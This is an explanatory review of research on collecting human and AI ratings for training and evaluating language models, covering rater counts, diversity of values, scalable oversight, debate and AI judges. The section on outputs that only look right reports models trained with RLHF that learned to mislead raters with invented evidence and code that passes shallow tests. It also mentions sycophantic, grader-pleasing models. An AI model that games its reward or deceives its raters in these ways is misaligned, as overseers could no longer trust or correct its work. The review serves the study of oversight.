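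In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) at Google Research used ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects to simulate two models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the cheapest way to tell them apart reliably. More items generally helped when testing whether a model matched the majority verdict, and more raters per item helped when testing whether it matched the range of opinion. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. With the right split between items and raters, about 1,000 judgments in total could be enough.

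Two results don't fit the explanation that some studies favour more items and others more raters because their goals differ. One is from *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026), which used conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. The task was to predict all three labels for the next line from some of the labels on the current one. Because the target was the full spread of votes, concentrating the labels on fewer lines should have worked better if the explanation were right. Instead, spreading them evenly did better in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant.

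Diminishing returns probably account for much of this. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues predicted one rater's label from the other raters' labels on the same line. On one dataset, seeing one label raised the probability given to the correct answer by 79% on average, and a second raised it by a further 25%. Concentrating labels on fewer lines therefore means giving up many first labels for less valuable second and third ones. The study had only three raters per line, so it can't show whether 20 would be worth having.

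The other awkward result is in Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They ran similar simulations to Korn and Welty's, but resampled real people's ratings, and where possible kept track of who had rated what. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably told the two models apart, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget, out of the values they tried up to 100:

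| Dataset | Matching the majority verdict | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 judgments, 1 rater per item | 1,000 judgments, 20 raters per item |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 5,000 judgments, 40 raters per item | 1,000 judgments, 100 raters per item |
| D3code (offensiveness, judged in 21 countries) | 10,000 judgments, 100 raters per item | 1,000 judgments, 100 raters per item |

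The right number of raters depends on how divided people are as well as on what the developer wants to know. If only the goal mattered, the middle column would show few raters throughout, but it does so only for Toxicity. This is probably because opinion on some subjects is so evenly divided that the majority view is hard to establish. If 90% of people find a comment offensive, a majority of five random raters will agree with them 99% of the time. If 55% do, five raters will get the majority view right only 59% of the time, and even 101 raters will do so only about 84% of the time.

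The number of judgments needed also depends on how many items each person rates. Workers had rated the Toxicity comments in batches of 20, and a harsh rater affects all 20. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for this, the number of judgments needed for the majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500. Considering only the number of judgments, and not how many people made them, can therefore make a dataset look more reliable than it is.

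Most of this evidence concerns testing models. When a reward model is trained, correct labels on similar items can offset a mistaken one, which is a reason to prefer more items. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) suggests that this advantage disappears as the budget grows. The study compared training on good labels costing $1 each, weak labels costing 10 cents each, and mixtures of the two. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. Adding raters is just one way to get a better label, so these thresholds don't translate directly into a number of raters.

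A developer need not give every item the same number. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict from a text alone how much raters would disagree about it, so that contested items could get more raters. The predictions were moderately useful, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual disagreement. They also propose an "opposition index" to separate opposed camps from mere scatter:

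2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings).

An even split between the two extremes gets a score of 1, and an even three-way split between low, middle and high gets 0.44. The models tended to underestimate polarisation in the most polarised items, which most need extra raters. Wen and colleagues tested a similar idea by collecting more labels where they expected them to be most informative. This worked better than spreading labels evenly on two of their three datasets, but worse on the third, where it was hard to predict from the text which lines needed more labels. A developer could run a small pilot to find out which situation applies.

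### What the choice of answers leaves out

Adding more raters won't reveal a preference for a kind of answer that none of them see. Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot for support. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes two secular replies, raters' choices between them won't show who would have preferred a religious one.

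In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. YouGov, a survey company, recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values. For example, one answer leaned towards traditional values, another leaned towards secular values, and a third balanced the two. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models.

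People in every country varied widely, though the most common position was near the middle. The models clustered together, favouring secular values and self-expression. Their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure is uncertain because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80–91% of those the researchers had labelled. But its errors are unlikely to explain why all 21 models favoured the same values.

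Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. Only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included at least one that expressed traditional values. More randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the words more than the values. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%, although the request did not say which values to include. The share of sets that included "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, rose from 30% to 53%.

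This also affected what models could learn. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods of steering a model towards each set of values. All four worked poorly with ordinary candidate answers, even when these came from 21 different models, and much better with deliberately varied answers from one model. Varied answers also help with the "potential" behaviour in Ngo's question, since raters can judge answers that a model could give but seldom does.

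Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgments include a written explanation. Ten raters are enough to tell a lopsided split from an even one, but by the formula above, an estimate of a 70% share would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The explanations may help show whether raters disagreed because they have different values or because they read the question differently, which votes alone can't show.

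Making raters choose one winner loses information, even when they have a good range of answers. Some Malaysians would say their country became independent in 1957, when Malaya left British rule, and others would say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use this example to argue that an answer can lose the vote and still be acceptable to most people. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to local questions as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they accepted. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three accepted more than one answer, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer with majority support.

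That figure is less striking than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The figure therefore doesn't show that the losing answers reflected distinct cultural viewpoints, although some of the participants' written reasons suggest that they did. Twenty people are also too few to represent Malaysian opinion. Still, a developer who had forced them to choose one best answer would not have learned that they found most of the answers acceptable.

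Because of that lost information, training can nearly eliminate acceptable answers. Suppose that everyone accepts both of two answers, but two thirds slightly prefer the first. A reward model that fits these choices will score the first answer higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning with λ at 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by exp(0.69/0.1), or about 1,000. Asking raters which answers are acceptable before asking which is best takes a few more clicks, but it lets a developer distinguish a mild preference between good answers from the rejection of a bad one.

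## Judging outputs that people cannot check unaided

Some outputs are either right or wrong, but raters can't tell which. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that works on ordinary inputs and fails on rare ones. If no rater tries a rare input, all of them will approve the program, and 20 more raters who check it the same way will approve it too. Training on those approvals rewards programs that only look right and makes them more common, even though the raters are as careful as before.

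### Outputs that only look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in two small models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

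Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them more often:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
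|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss, and extra raters would have made this worse. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority of five would have accepted 33% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards.

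After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to spot. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the outputs improved and misled people far less often, which shows that the original reward caused the problem.

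Raters had three minutes with a passage of nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. The study therefore shows what happens when raters have less time than the task requires, which is common in practice. With more time, they would probably have caught some of the mistakes. The models are also long out of date.

Newer models are better at giving correct answers, but they still optimize for the score. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 did well with users before OpenAI withdrew it. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at optimizing for what an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the same problem with an AI rater instead of a human one.

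### Sending people the doubtful cases

Methods that help people judge AI outputs too difficult for them to assess alone are called scalable oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested two of these methods together. One divides the work between people and an AI rater, a model that judges outputs in a person's place, and the other lets people use the AI rater's findings.

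The task was to decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from real conversations with Google's Gemini, and trained fact-checkers supplied the gold labels. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

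The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 online workers who rated the same sentences with ordinary web searches were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among an average of 5.5 of them raised this to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

On these totals, a developer might drop the people altogether. But there were 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less, and on these the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their lead on them:

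(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The gain is small because people saw only one sentence in seven. Sending them more would have lowered the total once these included sentences that the AI judged better than people did. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

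This method can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, of which only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, the other 125 mistakes would have remained, and overall accuracy would have been about 93.5% at most. To find those mistakes, a developer has to give people some of the confident cases as well.

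### What help to give

The researchers then gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI rater's output. An unaided group provided the baseline. These are the results on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
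| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the verdict did best when it was right, but they followed it so often when it was wrong that they lost most of the benefit, a problem researchers call over-reliance. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a model can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Of the nine kinds of help, only evidence alone produced a clear overall gain. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference.

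Every group with AI help had read several warnings, but these did not prevent over-reliance. A bonus for accuracy did not prevent it either. When the researchers repeated the experiment and offered to double workers' pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, those who saw the verdict still followed it when it was wrong.

To get enough answers for a majority vote, the researchers ran the evidence version again with a larger group. On the doubtful sentences, individual answers were right 75.1% of the time and majority answers 84.5%. Combining these majority answers with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Some of the rise from 89.3% may be due to practice rather than evidence, because workers from the earlier experiments could take part again.

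A later wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful ones they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the less practised group had scored with evidence. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Dividing the work still helped, bringing overall accuracy to 90.3% with unassisted raters. For this task, keeping experienced raters improved accuracy about as much as building them an assistant. A developer who tested the assistant only once would have missed this.

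### When research makes people surer of a mistake

Jain and colleagues' raters saw mainly the cases where the AI was unsure, and the most effective kind of help hid the AI's opinion. Raters don't always have those advantages, because someone checking a model's answer usually knows what the model answered and often knows that it is generally reliable. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position, using questions with two possible answers about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

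In the first study, 192 online workers each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which should make it harder to settle on one too early. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by always accepting the AI's initial answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It helped on questions the AI had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

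In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of suggested questions to look into, written by GPT-4. The freelancers did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total but were no more accurate than the AI. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so better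 suggestions might have helped.

After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more reliable. Participants did move further towards right answers than wrong ones, so the research had some value. Offering later participants $15 for every correct answer did not remove the problem.

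Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experimenters did not assign them at random. Still, the result suggests that finding people who are good at research may matter more than giving average ones an AI's opinion.

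In an earlier and more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers, compared with 5.6 in the others. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

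The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People also talk longer about questions they find difficult, which would produce the same pattern. In the other half of the experiment, which tested reading comprehension, the length of the conversation made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues used two assistants, both 2023 models. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot, so the 2025 results don't show how well people would do with one today. They also don't show that AI tools are useless to raters, since raters for Skywork-Reward-V2 produced better training data with tools than without them. But the raters with tools used AI to check two competing answers, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had one answer from a source they had reason to trust.

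### Debate as a source of reward labels

Another approach is to have a second AI look for mistakes. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another can attack it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. The judge's decision can serve as the reward in training. This helps if flaws are easier to recognize once pointed out, as bugs in a program often are.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how accurate such labels are, using weaker AI models as judges instead of people. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

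The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. For each kind,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy:

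| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The changes of −0.2 and +1.4 could easily be due to chance. The gain of 14.0 for the larger Qwen models depended partly on the prompt's wording, since it fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

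Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings and needs testing on others. Later rounds of argument produced no measurable gain, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, which costs less.

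These results don't establish that debate helps human raters. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in which people saw the AI rater's case for each verdict, and their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the unaided group's 67.3%. That was a weak test, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and the raters had a lot to read. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had beaten letting a modern leading model choose an answer and argue for it. The experiments with AI judges also used problems with checkable answers, where debate is least needed. It is unknown whether the gains would carry over to scientific plans or policy advice.

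### Whether AI raters can replace people

Research proposals are a good test case because no program can check them and even experts disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

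At first, the researchers agreed with each other about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgments, keeping the 92 pairs where the researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

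The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, and the others scored between about 41% and chance level or slightly above. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Some mistakes had simple causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

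Jain and colleagues' AI rater could beat online workers at checking facts because the web contained evidence for or against most claims. A research proposal contains much less that can be looked up, and a model that is good at solving problems may not be able to identify which ones experts think are worth solving.

An AI rater that matches the experts may also still be wrong. Each gold label records one confident researcher's opinion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were more valuable. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each, and a reader of the forum post on *TASTE* doubted that the available resources allowed for a considered opinion. The 77% also applies only to pairs chosen because somebody had a strong preference. On a typical pair, the experts agreed so little that an AI rater had hardly any shared human judgment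 to reproduce.
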